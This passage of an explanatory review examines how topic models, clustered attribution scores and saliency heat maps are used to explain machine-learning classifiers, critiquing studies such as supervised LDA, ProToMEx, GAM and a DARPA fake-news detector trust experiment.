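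Showing the contributions is better, but they depend partly on a convention. If the developer adds 1 to every weight and subtracts 1 from the total, every prediction stays the same, because the shares always add up to 1. The contributions are now 0, 0.9 and 0.15, and topic 1 no longer seems to lower the total. The difference between any two weights stays the same. If a tenth of the review moved from topic 1 to topic 2, the total would rise by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 under either convention. A user should therefore interpret a topic's weight relative to the others. Blei and McAuliffe leave out the added constant because it would be redundant, which settles the convention for their model.

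Fitting the topics first and the weights afterwards may also produce topics that have little to do with the answer, because LDA finds the themes that best account for the words. Blei and McAuliffe give the example of predicting a film's rating from a review. Useful topics would separate words like "excellent" and "terrible", but LDA may sort the reviews by genre if genre has the strongest influence on their vocabulary.

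Their solution, supervised LDA, adds a step to the recipe. Once the words have their topics, the recipe draws the label from a distribution that depends on

η₁*z̄*₁ + η₂*z̄*₂ + … + η*ₖz̄ₖ*

where *z̄*ₖ is the fraction of the document's words that belong to topic *k* and ηₖ is the topic's weight. For a numerical rating, this sum is the expected rating. The program fits topics and weights together, so it favours assignments that bring the sum closer to the known rating as well as accounting for the words. Words that occur in the same genre but in reviews with opposite ratings can then end up in different topics. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) describes how later researchers extended the method to categories, by turning one such sum per category into probabilities.

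Blei and McAuliffe tested supervised LDA by predicting film ratings and the political tone of US Senate amendments. In both cases it predicted better than a regression on ordinary LDA topics. It also predicted better than the lasso, a regression on individual features that sets many of their weights to zero.

In supervised LDA, the label depends on the topics of the words that actually occur rather than on the underlying shares θ, so any topic that affects the prediction must also account for some of the text. Blei and McAuliffe explain that if the label depended on θ, the program could use some topics only to explain the labels and others only to explain the words. A topic might then have a large weight and an almost meaningless word list.

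A panel of these topics with their weights accurately shows the last step of the model, which computes the prediction from the weighted sum, but it doesn't show how the model gets topic fractions from words. As the "view" example shows, a word can belong to different topics in different reviews, and adding a word can change the topics of its neighbours. Someone who finds "view" in the list for a positive topic therefore can't conclude that the word will raise the score of every review that contains it.

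### Topics compared with a model's answers afterwards

Developers often want to explain a neural network that doesn't use topics. Oved, Feder and Reichart (2019) tried this in *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players*. They collected 1,337 interviews with 36 leading players and trained networks to predict whether a player would go above or below his recent average in the next game on seven measures, including points, fouls and shot distance.

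The best text-only model was built on BERT, a language model trained on general text before being adapted to a task. It predicted whole games correctly 57.5% to 63.4% of the time, 2 to 8 percentage points better than always giving the more common answer.

To see what the model had picked up, Oved and colleagues fitted LDA to the training interviews. They then split the test interviews by the model's own predictions, ignoring what the players actually did, and looked for the topic that best distinguished "above average" from "below average". The score of topic *k* was

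Σᵢ *ŷ*ᵢ × θᵢₖ

where θᵢₖ is the topic's share of interview *i*, and *ŷ*ᵢ is 1 if the model predicted "above" and −1 if it predicted "below". These are the first words of the winning topics for three measures:

| Predicted to be above average | Most probable words in the topic |
|---|---|
| Fouls | aggressive, defensively, guard, adjustment, transition |
| Points | fun, star, see, great, think |
| Share of shots that score | year, team, season, championship, think |

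Oved and colleagues interpret the points topic as joyfulness and suggest that the model had learned to associate positive feeling with scoring. In six of the seven tasks, the model's average confidence in "above" rose steadily with the share of the winning topic. They had fitted the topics without using any network's predictions, so they could also use the topics to compare two networks. The BERT model's predictions correlated more strongly with the topics than a weaker model's did.

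I think these lists are too easy to believe. The formula adds up shares without averaging them within each group, so a topic can score high because it is common. Suppose the model predicts "above" for 60 interviews and "below" for 40. A topic with a share of 0.3 in every interview scores 18 − 12 = 6, although it doesn't distinguish the groups. A topic with a share of 0.1 in the first group and 0.05 in the second scores only 6 − 2 = 4.

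The selection also makes the method look better. With 36 topics and 7 measures, there were 252 pairs, and some would show an association by chance. Oved and colleagues displayed only the selected topics and explained that most of the others were not informative. For the two measures of shot distance, even the selected topics seemed unrelated to the task. The researchers found this unsurprising for three-point shots, which the model predicted badly. But an inaccurate model still responds to something in the text, and the topics were supposed to show what.

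Even a strong correlation would not show that the network uses a topic. "Fun", "star" and "fan" might come from interviews about the All-Star game, an exhibition match, and the network might have responded to other words common in those interviews. Oved and colleagues point out that if the topics matched the network's predictions perfectly, the topic model could replace the network. Since this rarely happens, they say, researchers need to measure how much of the network's behaviour the topics account for.

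### Topics fitted to a classifier's labels

*ProToMEx* (Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn, 2026) presents a method that learns topics from tables of features, such as income and age, together with the classifier's answers. It is meant to separate different reasons for the same answer. For example, a bank's model might refuse some applicants for low income combined with high debt and others for an unstable employment history. A single ranking of features would mix the two reasons.

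LDA needs documents made of words, so the method writes one for each case:

1. Run the classifier on many cases and record its labels.
2. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, and count how common each interval is among the cases with a given label.
3. Turn each feature value into a word such as "income: low", and repeat it more often the more common that interval is for the label.
4. Add a word for the label itself, repeated as often as the most heavily weighted feature values.
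5. Fit LDA to the documents.

If each entry can appear up to three times, the document for a refused applicant might contain "income: low" three times, "debt: high" twice, "age: 40s" once and "label: refused" three times. Each resulting topic is a single distribution over feature values and labels.

For a global explanation of "refused", ProToMEx shows every topic that gives the word "label: refused" more than a minimum probability. For a local explanation, it gets the classifier's label for the new case, writes a document for that case and shows the topics whose shares of the document exceed a threshold. If two topics exceed it, the user sees two possible reasons side by side, which a heat map cannot show.

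The repeats measure how common a value is among cases with the label, not how much the value affects the classifier's answer. If most applicants are in their twenties, "age: 20s" will get the maximum number of repeats in the documents of both accepted and refused applicants, even if the classifier ignores age. A user who saw it near the top of a "refused" topic could wrongly conclude that the bank penalises young applicants.

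Georgara and colleagues first tested the method on nine artificial datasets in which known patterns of feature values determined the labels. They compared topics with patterns using a similarity measure that cannot exceed 1. The average similarity between the topics and the patterns ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. For individual cases, the similarity between the most probable topic and the pattern that had produced the case ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. The topics tended to contain the pattern plus some extra features. This shows that the method can recover structure in the data, but the network might have reached the same labels in another way.

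They also checked, on four public datasets, how many of the features that SHAP rated as influential were missing from the topics. They report fewer than three missing in most cases. Their own figures contradict this for the lung cancer data, where about two thirds of the explanations missed between four and six.

A method that lists nearly every feature will miss very few, so the raw counts are hard to interpret without a comparison. In the lung data, SHAP and ProToMEx each picked out about 10.2 of 15 features on average. A random list of that length would miss about 10.2 × (1 − 10.2/15) = 3.3 of SHAP's features, while ProToMEx missed 4.0. In the loan data, ProToMEx listed 9.6 of 13 features and missed 1.2 of SHAP's 5.3, where a random list would miss about 1.4. The topics therefore agreed with SHAP no better than chance in the lung data and only slightly better in the loan data. This gives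 no reason to trust the topics, but it doesn't prove them wrong either, because SHAP has serious limits of its own.

After a setup of up to two minutes, ProToMEx explained a case in about a thousandth of a second, 19 to 30 times faster than LIME. Georgara and colleagues have not yet tested it on users but plan to do so next.

### Topics built from a network's internal features

A list of single words describes a theme only crudely. In *Beyond Top Words* (2026), Joh and Yu replace the words with short phrases that describe features inside a neural network. Their method, MonoTM, starts with an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of 4,096 numbers. These numbers individually have no obvious meaning, so Joh and Yu train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the list from a small number of learned features. Each document activates only a few of these features,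 and ideally each feature stands for one idea.

A language model then writes a label for each feature. It receives ten documents that activate the feature most strongly, ten that activate it moderately and ten that don't activate it, and describes in a few words what the active ones have in common. Another language model checks the label by reading 60 documents, half of which activate the feature, and using the label to guess which ones do. Joh and Yu summarise its guesses with an F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds all the active documents without any false alarms.

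MonoTM treats the active features as the words of a document and fits LDA to them. Joh and Yu tested this step by comparing the topics with categories that people had already assigned. On a collection of newsgroup posts, MonoTM reached an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.37 for ordinary LDA on words and 0.58 for the best of the other methods. On Reuters news stories, ordinary LDA did better on the measure that gives most weight to common categories, while MonoTM did slightly better on the measure that treats all categories equally.

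The features that help sort the documents are often hard to label. With one setting of the autoencoder for the newsgroup posts, 35% of the features had labels that scored at least 0.8, and the topics matched the human categories with an F1 score of 0.56. When Joh and Yu let each document activate four times as many features, the F1 score rose to 0.66, but the share of features with labels scoring at least 0.8 fell to 14%. Removing the poorly labelled features generally made the topics worse.

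They therefore use all the features to compute the topic shares but show the user only the well-labelled ones. When they examined the display, the labels came from a different autoencoder than the shares, so the phrases are descriptions added after the topics were computed. Joh and Yu also checked whether the display was missing important features. In the newsgroup posts and scientific abstracts, most of those left out had a similar labelled feature in the same topic. In the Reuters stories, about 71% of the strongly associated features left out seemed to concern format, style or numbers. A classifier could well rely on such features without the user seeing them.

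MonoTM's phrases can be more informative than words. For one group of posts, word lists suggested the name "Gun rights", while the phrases suggested "American culture wars", which also covered arguments about sexuality and civil liberties. But MonoTM describes a collection of texts, and the features it labels belong to the embedding model. If a different network makes the predictions, users can't learn anything about that network from the topics until a developer connects them to its answers.

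### Grouping heat maps instead of words

A related approach groups predictions that have similar attribution scores, so that a few typical heat maps can represent thousands. Building clusters from these scores ties them more closely to the predictions, but any faults in the scoring method also affect the clusters.

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called GAM. GAM drops the signs of the scores, rescales them to add up to 1 and measures how differently two predictions rank the features. It then groups the predictions around medoids, which are real predictions chosen to be as close as possible to the rest of their group. The user sees each medoid's scores and the size of its group.

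Dropping the signs can group opposite cases together. If one applicant's scores are 0.8 for income and 0.2 for age, and another's are −0.8 and −0.2, GAM treats them as identical, although income helped the first applicant and hurt the second. One of the two distance measures also ignores any difference that doesn't change how the features rank. Under that measure, the distance is zero between an applicant for whom income mattered far more than age and one for whom it mattered only slightly more.

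Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. In half the cases only A predicted the label, and in the other half only B did. With LIME scores, GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047 cases, each dominated by the right feature. When A was the predictive feature in three quarters of the cases, the groups held 72% and 28% of them. But with integrated gradients, the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline. The baseline they chose gave 610 cases to A and 1,390 to B, which matches neither version of the data.

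In another test, 55 online workers used GAM's bar chart to choose the three least important of ten unnamed features for removal. In 94% of cases they chose the three that contained random noise. This shows that people can find the shortest bars. When 55 credit specialists compared GAM with an older method that selects a varied set of LIME explanations, they split about evenly among GAM, the older method and no preference.

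*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) lets data scientists adjust the clusters. The program compresses the attribution scores, divides the predictions into clusters and draws each prediction as a dot, with similar predictions close together. To make the clusters easier to see, it pulls dots in the same cluster towards each other. This widens the gaps between clusters, so a user may see sharply distinct kinds of decision where the scores vary gradually.

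One of their examples used a credit model in which a data scientist had replaced the most influential features with random numbers. About two thirds of the applicants then fell into a cluster with no strong scores. A heat map scaled to its own maximum would have hidden this by giving each of those applicants bright colours. Chan and colleagues also interviewed five data scientists who tried the program. Most distrusted the layout of the dots, and one asked what a dot's location meant.

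Spectral relevance analysis applies the same idea to images. It shrinks the heat maps to a common size and groups those with similar bright areas. If the heat maps for many photographs of one class are bright in the same corner, a developer can look there for a caption or watermark. The method works best when the suspicious feature is in the same place in every image, since a logo whose position varies produces maps with little in common.

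### What a word list leaves out

Designers usually show five to ten words per topic. Experiments have tested whether people can make sense of such lists, but someone who understands every listed word still knows only a small part of the topic. For example, if ten words each have a probability of 0.02, they cover only 20% of the topic, and about 40 of the 50 words that a review draws from the topic would be missing from the list. Two topics could also share the same ten words and differ in the other 80%.

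LDA ignores word order. "The room was good but the location was not" and "The location was good but the room was not" contain exactly the same words, so they get the same topic shares. A network that uses word order can give them different scores for room quality, and no set of LDA topics can explain the difference.

The display also doesn't show choices the developer made before fitting the topics. *The supervised hierarchical Dirichlet process* (2014) notes that supervised LDA needs the number of topics in advance, and proposes a model that doesn't. Too few topics merge separate themes, and too many split one theme into several that each look minor. Oved and colleagues chose 36 because it gave the highest coherence, a measure of how well a topic's top words go together. This favours lists that read well, whether or not they match anything in the network. Joh and Yu set the number to match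 the human categories in their test collections, which a developer with unlabelled texts could not do.

A second run on the same texts can produce different topics because the fitting methods start from arbitrary values and may stop at a local optimum. The topic numbers are also arbitrary, so topic 23 in one run may correspond to topic 4 in the next, or to no topic at all. A user who sees only the final panel cannot tell which topics would reappear in another run, but the developer can check by fitting the model several times and comparing the word lists.

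A topic's correlation with the predictions does not show whether a black-box model uses that topic. To test whether the basketball model responds to aggressive talk, a developer would have to rewrite the aggressive passages in the interviews and run the model again. The results of deleting those passages would be harder to interpret, because topic shares always add up to 1, so removing one topic's words increases the shares of the others.

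## A fake-news detector that explained itself with keyword heat maps

In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year programme on explainable AI. Its intended users included intelligence analysts, who get recommendations from algorithms that search large amounts of data. Many of these recommendations are false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which to pursue. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, say that the programme aimed for such users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, which they define as knowing when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to.

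Gunning and Aha's overview says that the team led by Texas A&M University, one of eleven that built systems, would show predictive features with heat maps and topic modelling clusters "over multiple news". Gunning's earlier slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), have almost the same description but with "multiple views", so "news" may be a misprint. The team probably planned several linked displays, and not necessarily one that compared news stories.

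### What happened to the topic clusters

The team's papers on fake news include heat maps but no topic clusters. *XFake* (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019) describes an early detector for political claims, built with DARPA money. The detector highlighted important words, drew bar charts of other features such as the speaker, and showed decision trees and similar past claims. The team's later detector has an entry in the programme's public toolkit, XAITK's *Detecting Mis-Information with XAI*, which doesn't mention clusters either. By contrast, the toolkit's index, *Capabilities by Tag*, lists ten contributions under "Saliency". The team gave no reason in these publications for leaving out the clusters, and it may never have built them.

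One of XFake's three models used only eight features of style, such as the share of adjectives and the presence of an exclamation mark. It was right 53.2% of the time on data split about evenly between true and false claims, barely better than chance. It still supplied 28% of the final score and had its own chart, which a user could read correctly and learn almost nothing about whether the claim was true.

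Yang and colleagues tested XFake on 147 online workers. They report that explanations helped people predict the system's answers but took extra time to read. They left out the numbers for lack of space, so readers can't tell how large either effect was. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a survey of research on misleading content, still cites XFake as an example of visual explanation.

### The assistant and its explanations

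The team's main user study is *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Participants went through a queue of headlines, each with a list of related articles, and had to share 12 stories they believed were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. An assistant provided a verdict, which participants opened with a click.

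The researchers trained the assistant on 4,638 headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and 30,599 related articles from Google searches. They gave every article the same label as its headline, so an accurate article that debunked a rumour counted as fake. The assistant averaged the scores of four models:

| Model | What it used | Accuracy on test data | What it could show users |
|---|---|---|---|
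| Headline network | Headline | 72.00% | Attention weights for words in the headline |
| Hierarchical attention network | Headline and articles | 76.04% | Importance of each article, and its top three sentences |
| Mimic model | Headline, articles and their sources | 72.08% | Relative importance of headline, article and source |
| Article network | Headline and articles | Not reported | Attention weights for words in the articles |

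The mimic model was a set of decision trees trained to reproduce the outputs of a neural network, because trees are easier to explain. Averaging all four models gave an accuracy of 73.65%, slightly lower than that of the hierarchical network alone.

Mohseni and colleagues recruited 220 online workers and divided them equally among five versions of the website:

- no assistant;
- the assistant's prediction and confidence, without an explanation;
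- the same, with a heat map of keywords in the headline and articles;
- the same, with charts of how much each article and its source counted, and the top three sentences;
- the same, with all of these explanations.

They excluded 19 people who spent less than ten minutes on the task or barely interacted with the website. The remaining 201 participants spent an average of 32 minutes on the news.

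Everyone saw the same queue, in which true and fake stories alternated. The researchers chose the stories so that the assistant made one mistake after every three correct predictions, which fixed its accuracy at 75%. They didn't tell participants about this pattern, and they never revealed whether a story was true, because news readers rarely find out right away.

The keyword heat map showed only part of how the assistant worked. It came from two of the four models, so it left out the importance of an article's source. It also used attention weights, which don't show whether the answer depends on a highlighted word or whether the word pointed towards "true" or "fake". The researchers also removed very small scores to make the map easier to read.

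### What the participants understood and believed

For the last four stories, participants guessed the assistant's verdict before seeing it. Afterwards they estimated its accuracy, from 0 to 100%. The researchers also measured how often each person's decisions matched the assistant's.

| Explanation | Verdicts guessed correctly | Estimated accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 53.05% | About 0.70 |
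| Keyword heat map | 54.65% | 45.55% | 0.51 |
| Article and source attributions | Not reported | 58.70% | About 0.70 |
| All explanations | 62.20% | 50.38% | About 0.70 |

People who saw every explanation guessed significantly better than people who saw only the heat map, but neither group differed significantly from people who saw no explanation. Mohseni and colleagues say the heat map had a negative effect on understanding, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. Each person answered four questions, so the worst group averaged about 2.2 correct guesses (54.65%) and the best about 2.5 (62.20%), a difference of only about a third of a question.

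Participants' comments were more encouraging. When asked how the assistant reasoned, 63.5% of the heat map group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those who saw no explanation. Most people who saw article and source attributions mentioned related articles or their sources. Participants had clearly noticed what kind of information their display showed, but someone can know that an assistant looks for keywords without knowing which ones make it answer "fake". One participant thought they understood the assistant until they took the quiz, where they got only one guess in four right.

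Mohseni and colleagues report only one significant pairwise difference in estimated accuracy, between the heat map group and the group shown article and source attributions. The heat map group's estimate was 7.5 percentage points lower than that of the group with no explanation, but this could be chance. The statistical evidence for the drop in agreement is much stronger. The heat map group differed from each of the other three with *p* < 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the displays had no effect.

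### How accurate could the estimates have been?

No group's average estimate came close to 75%. This is not very surprising, because participants could judge the assistant only against their own beliefs about the news.

Without an assistant, 68.4% of the stories that people shared were true. For a rough calculation, suppose someone can tell true stories from fake ones 68% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. Both will be right in 0.75 × 0.68 = 51% of cases and both wrong in 0.25 × 0.32 = 8%, so they will agree about 59% of the time. Someone who counted accurately and treated every disagreement as the assistant's mistake would put its accuracy at 59%, almost exactly the estimate given by the group with article and source attributions.

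Someone who knew nothing about the assistant could guess its verdict correctly about 59% of the time by assuming that it agreed with them. The group with all explanations did only slightly better than this, and the heat map group did worse.

Agreement of 0.51 is also lower than someone would reach by ignoring the assistant. The heat map group may have judged news poorly or deliberately gone against the assistant, but the low figure may also reflect how the researchers calculated agreement. They counted the stories that a participant had inspected and agreed with the assistant about, then divided by all the stories that the participant shared or reported. If "inspected" means opening the prediction, an unopened prediction lowers the rate as much as a rejected one. People who saw all the explanations opened 95% of the predictions, and the heat map group used the assistant significantly less.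 For example, a group that opened 75% of predictions and agreed with 68% of those would score 0.51. Part of the drop may therefore come from people losing interest in the assistant rather than rejecting its predictions.

### Did people adjust their trust appropriately?

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped people avoid trusting the assistant too much. In their account, people in the heat map group discovered that the assistant classified news by keywords alone, found this unconvincing and trusted it less.

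There is a good case for this, because participants never learned which verdicts were right, and the assistant's apparent reasoning was some of the best evidence they had. Keywords are a weak basis for judging whether a story is true, and 27.2% of all participants worried that the assistant would miss context or sarcasm. The 75% accuracy figure applies only to a queue that the researchers arranged. The assistant might do much worse on stories about new subjects, or on satire written in the style of ordinary news. A user who expects that understands something the accuracy figure doesn't show. DARPA wanted explanations to help people anticipate how a system would behave in new situations, but the study didn't test that.

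However, when the researchers asked people how accurate the assistant was, the heat map group's average answer was the furthest from its actual accuracy of 75%. It was 29 points too low, compared with 22 points without an explanation and 16 with article and source attributions. Every group underestimated the assistant on average, so overtrust wasn't the problem on this measure. Some individuals may still have overestimated it, but lowering everyone's estimate would not have improved calibration overall.

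The heat map group's belief about the assistant was also only partly right, because the assistant used words but also weighed whole articles and their sources. In this group, 43.1% complained that the assistant lacked information or saw only one side of a story, compared with an average of 19.3% in the other groups. They were reacting to the display's limits as much as the assistant's. People who saw the same heat map alongside the other explanations agreed with the assistant about 70% of the time, so the keywords alone can't account for the drop, although poor explanations have lowered trust in other experiments too. *Context, Credibility, and Control* (2025), a later study of people using AI tools against misinformation, also favours systems that provide more context and let users ask questions.

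Whether the lower agreement was appropriate depends on which verdicts people rejected, and Mohseni and colleagues don't report agreement separately for right and wrong verdicts. Suppose the assistant gives 100 verdicts, 75 of them right, and a user agrees with 51. If those 51 are all right, the user also rejects all 25 wrong ones and decides correctly in 76 cases. If the 51 include all 25 wrong verdicts, the user decides correctly in only 26. If people became less willing to follow the assistant regardless of whether it was right, a fall in agreement from 0.70 to 0.51 would mean nearly 10 fewer correct decisions in 100.

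This gap matters because a central claim of the DARPA programme is that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Turek draws this conclusion in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from 2021, where he also reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. The fake-news study had the assistant make one mistake in every four stories, so its data could have been used to test the claim, but the published averages can't be.

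Mohseni, Yang and colleagues changed the abstract of *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* between the 2020 version and the final one (2021). They first wrote that people adjusted their trust "accordingly for model limitations", and later that people did so according to their *perceptions* of those limitations. The evidence fits the later wording much better, because people formed an opinion of the assistant from what they saw, and those who saw only keywords relied on it less.

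### Did people share more accurate news?

Mohseni and colleagues compared only three groups on the quality of the stories they shared. Without an assistant, 68.4% of the shared stories were true. With the assistant and all the explanations, 75.05% were true, a difference of borderline significance (*p* = 0.050). The stories shared with all the explanations were not significantly better than those shared with the prediction and confidence alone. The paper gives no figure for the group that saw only the heat map, so that group's lower agreement may have improved or worsened what it shared.

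Participants could have achieved even the improvement to 75.05% without understanding an explanation, by sharing every story the assistant labelled true. Half the stories in the queue were true, and the assistant mislabelled true and false stories equally often, so about 75% of the stories it labelled true really were.

The researchers also found that people who were better at guessing the assistant's verdicts tended to share more true stories (*r* = 0.305, a modest correlation). They suggest that these people could anticipate the assistant's failures and avoid them. But knowledge of the news would produce the same pattern. Someone who already knew which stories were true would share only those, and would correctly guess 75% of the assistant's verdicts by assuming it was always right.

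### How trust changed during the task

*Trust Evolution Over Time in Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses how estimates of the assistant's accuracy changed during the task. The researchers asked 160 participants for an estimate one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. They then sorted people by the pattern of their three answers:

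| Pattern | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Rose, then fell | 36.3% |
| Rose throughout | 23.6% |
| Fell throughout | 21.0% |
| Stayed the same | 10.8% |
| Fell, then rose | 8.3% |

The patterns differed significantly between displays (*p* = 0.033). Most people who saw the keyword heat map gave their highest estimate at the second measurement, then lowered it. Steady increases were more common among people who saw no explanation or saw article attributions. If people had answered only one questionnaire, two thirds of the way through, the heat map could have looked much better than it did at the end.

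The researchers call the most common pattern overtrust that people later corrected. But as they describe it, the pattern depends on whether someone's estimates of the assistant's accuracy rose or fell, not on how those estimates compared with its real accuracy. A person who answered 40%, 60% and 50% would count as correcting their overtrust, although all three estimates were too low. The paper also puts the assistant's accuracy at 66.6%, but one mistake after every three correct predictions gives 75%.

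The late fall in the heat map group may not have come from the heat map alone. In the main study, participants had to guess the assistant's verdicts during the last third of the task, just before the final estimate. If the people in this analysis also had to guess, some may have lowered their estimate because they had just found the assistant's verdicts hard to predict. The heat map group had the most reason to do so, since its guesses were the least accurate.

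## What people read from a heat map: misjudged words and predicted answers

In the fake-news study, people who saw only the keyword heat map were poor at guessing the assistant's verdicts. They may have misread the colours, or they may have read them correctly and still been unable to predict the verdict on the next headline. Experimenters have mostly studied perception and prediction separately. Perception comes first, because a user who misjudges the colours has little chance of learning anything from them.

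### How important does a coloured word look?

In a heat map of a sentence, a darker shade is meant to show that a word was more important to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the shades that way. They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with words shaded in red, and presented the shading as an AI's reasons for calling each sentence positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the model.

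The researchers used no model and drew new random scores for each worker. With a real model's scores, a word like "horrible" would usually be dark red, so a high rating could reflect either the colour or the word's meaning. Random scores separate the two, because "horrible" is pale as often as it is dark.

Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings. It estimates a separate curve for each property of a word or sentence and accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others. If people responded only to the colour, every curve except the one for colour would be flat.

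The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. They then ran it with 60 new participants and real scores, which they computed with integrated gradients for English reviews. The table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Property | English reviews, random scores | German fact-checking, random scores | English reviews, real scores |
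|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Place in the sentence, capital letters, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

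Colour had by far the strongest effect. In the first study, its curve spans roughly ten units on the statistical model's internal scale, while each of the other curves spans about one or less. People read the map broadly as intended, with some smaller errors.

Word length was the only distortion found in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger red box behind it, so Schuff and colleagues suspect that people partly responded to the amount of red rather than its shade. They are less sure why ratings fell for the longest words. In German, where long words are common, ratings levelled off at around 15 letters instead of falling.

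People also judged each shade against the others in the sentence. They rated the same red lower when other words were darker, and lower in a long sentence than in a short one. One worker gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest of four shades. This limits what a developer can achieve by putting all heat maps on a common colour scale, because readers will see the same red as strong in one sentence and weak in another even if it always stands for the same score.

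Ratings drifted upwards through all 150 sentences of the first study, perhaps because people saved the high ratings until they had seen how dark the red could get. In the German study the drift stopped about halfway, possibly because the sentences were longer and people saw more coloured words early on. An auditor who has seen only a few heat maps might therefore judge them by a different standard from one who has seen hundreds.

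Finally, words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3, commenting that they couldn't see why the end of a sentence would matter. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as a mental shortcut, in which people replace the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier one of what would matter to them. More charitably, workers were asked what they *thought* had mattered. Someone who suspected that the heat map was unreliable might reasonably give some weight to their own knowledge of language, though that would not justify the effect of word length.

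The 60 participants in the last study also tried two alternative displays. One was a corrected heat map. The researchers used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker. The other display replaced the colours with bars set apart from the text. The bars were the same width for every word and used a scale with a fixed top and bottom.

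The bars removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours removed the upward drift but produced a new distortion from word length, as large as the old one. Neither display removed most of the other distortions. The researchers had expected the bars to stop people from judging each word against its neighbours, because a bar has a visible top and bottom, but people still did so.

### Does the map match the object?

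A natural first check of a photograph's heat map is whether the colour falls on the object the model named. Zhao, Li and Berger studied how the way a map is drawn affects this judgement in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2023). They used Grad-CAM to compute maps for an image network and drew them as ordinary heat maps, as contour lines like those on a weather chart, or as masks that show only the pixels above a cut-off.

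Each of 90 participants saw one kind of drawing. For each of 60 photographs, they looked at nine versions of the same map with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and picked any they thought faithfully captured an outlined object. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because they expected people to agree about the clear cases however the maps were drawn.

Approval rose with the overlap between map and object, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. An increase of 0.1 added about 0.8 approvals out of nine for heat maps and contours, but only about 0.4 for masks. One map of a polar bear received six approvals as a heat map and three as a mask. The person who saw the heat map seemed to disregard the dim areas around the bear and overlook a dark gap at its waist, which cut the bear in two in the mask.

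People also preferred maps that covered too much to maps that covered too little. Maps that spilled well beyond the object received 3.6 approvals on average, against 2.4 for maps that marked only a small part of it. This preference could mislead someone who is checking a model. A network that recognises teddy bears by their faces should produce a small patch on the face, and a network that also uses the bed behind them should produce a larger one. Many people would say the larger patch captures the bear better, although a network should not rely on the bed to recognise a bear.

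Zhao and colleagues point out that a good match can also mislead users about the model's answer. If a map covers most of a beagle on a lawn, a user will expect the model to predict "beagle", but it may have predicted "grass". They asked participants only about the match, not the model's answer, so their results don't show how often people make this mistake.

### Why would "problems" count in a product's favour?

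Someone who sees which words matter to a prediction may still not know why they matter. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) gives two examples from Amazon reviews. The word "problems" is evidence that the reviewer liked the product, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". In reviews of car accessories, "fit" is evidence that the reviewer disliked the product, because buyers tend to mention the fit only when it is bad.

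For each of five product categories, researchers trained a linear classifier on 200,000 reviews to tell one-star reviews from five-star ones. They picked words that had a real effect on the classifier's accuracy but whose direction would be surprising or hard to guess, and asked 300 online workers whether each word pointed to a one-star or a five-star review. The workers saw single words rather than heat maps. A reader who sees "problems" in the colour for "positive" faces a similar puzzle, although the heat map shows the direction.

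Without help, people got the direction right half the time, no better than guessing, which is unsurprising for words chosen to be confusing. When they got it right, they believed only about half the time that an AI *should* treat the word as strong evidence. So people were reluctant to accept useful evidence that made no sense to them, and a user who feels this way about a heat map may distrust a model that is working well.

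Of the kinds of help the researchers tried, a pie chart of the positive and negative reviews containing the word is the closest to a heat map, because it shows a direction and a strength but no reason. People who saw the chart judged the direction correctly more often than people with no help, but they had trouble describing when a reviewer would use the word that way. They also found the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Combining the chart with example reviews or with common phrases such as "no more problems" gave the best results, but people were still no more confident in their answers.

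Learning why a word has its weight can also lead people to overestimate the model. The classifier treats every word separately, so it can't recognise the phrase "no more problems", but someone who reads that phrase may assume it does. In a review that complains of "constant problems", the word "problems" still counts in the product's favour, and other words have to outweigh it. The phrases explain why the classifier learned a positive weight for "problems", but they don't describe how it processes a particular review.

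Qu and colleagues warn that people who are given no reason may invent one, and they cite the study of randomly coloured words as evidence that this happens. The evidence is thin, because Schuff and colleagues measured ratings and made comments optional. In one published comment, a worker explained giving 7 to the word "it" in a sentence about someone who "took care of it". The worker reasoned that "it" means nothing outside that phrase, so the AI must be judging the word by itself. Because the colour was random, the comment shows that people can invent explanations for a heat map, but it doesn't show how often they do.

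### Guessing what an image network will say

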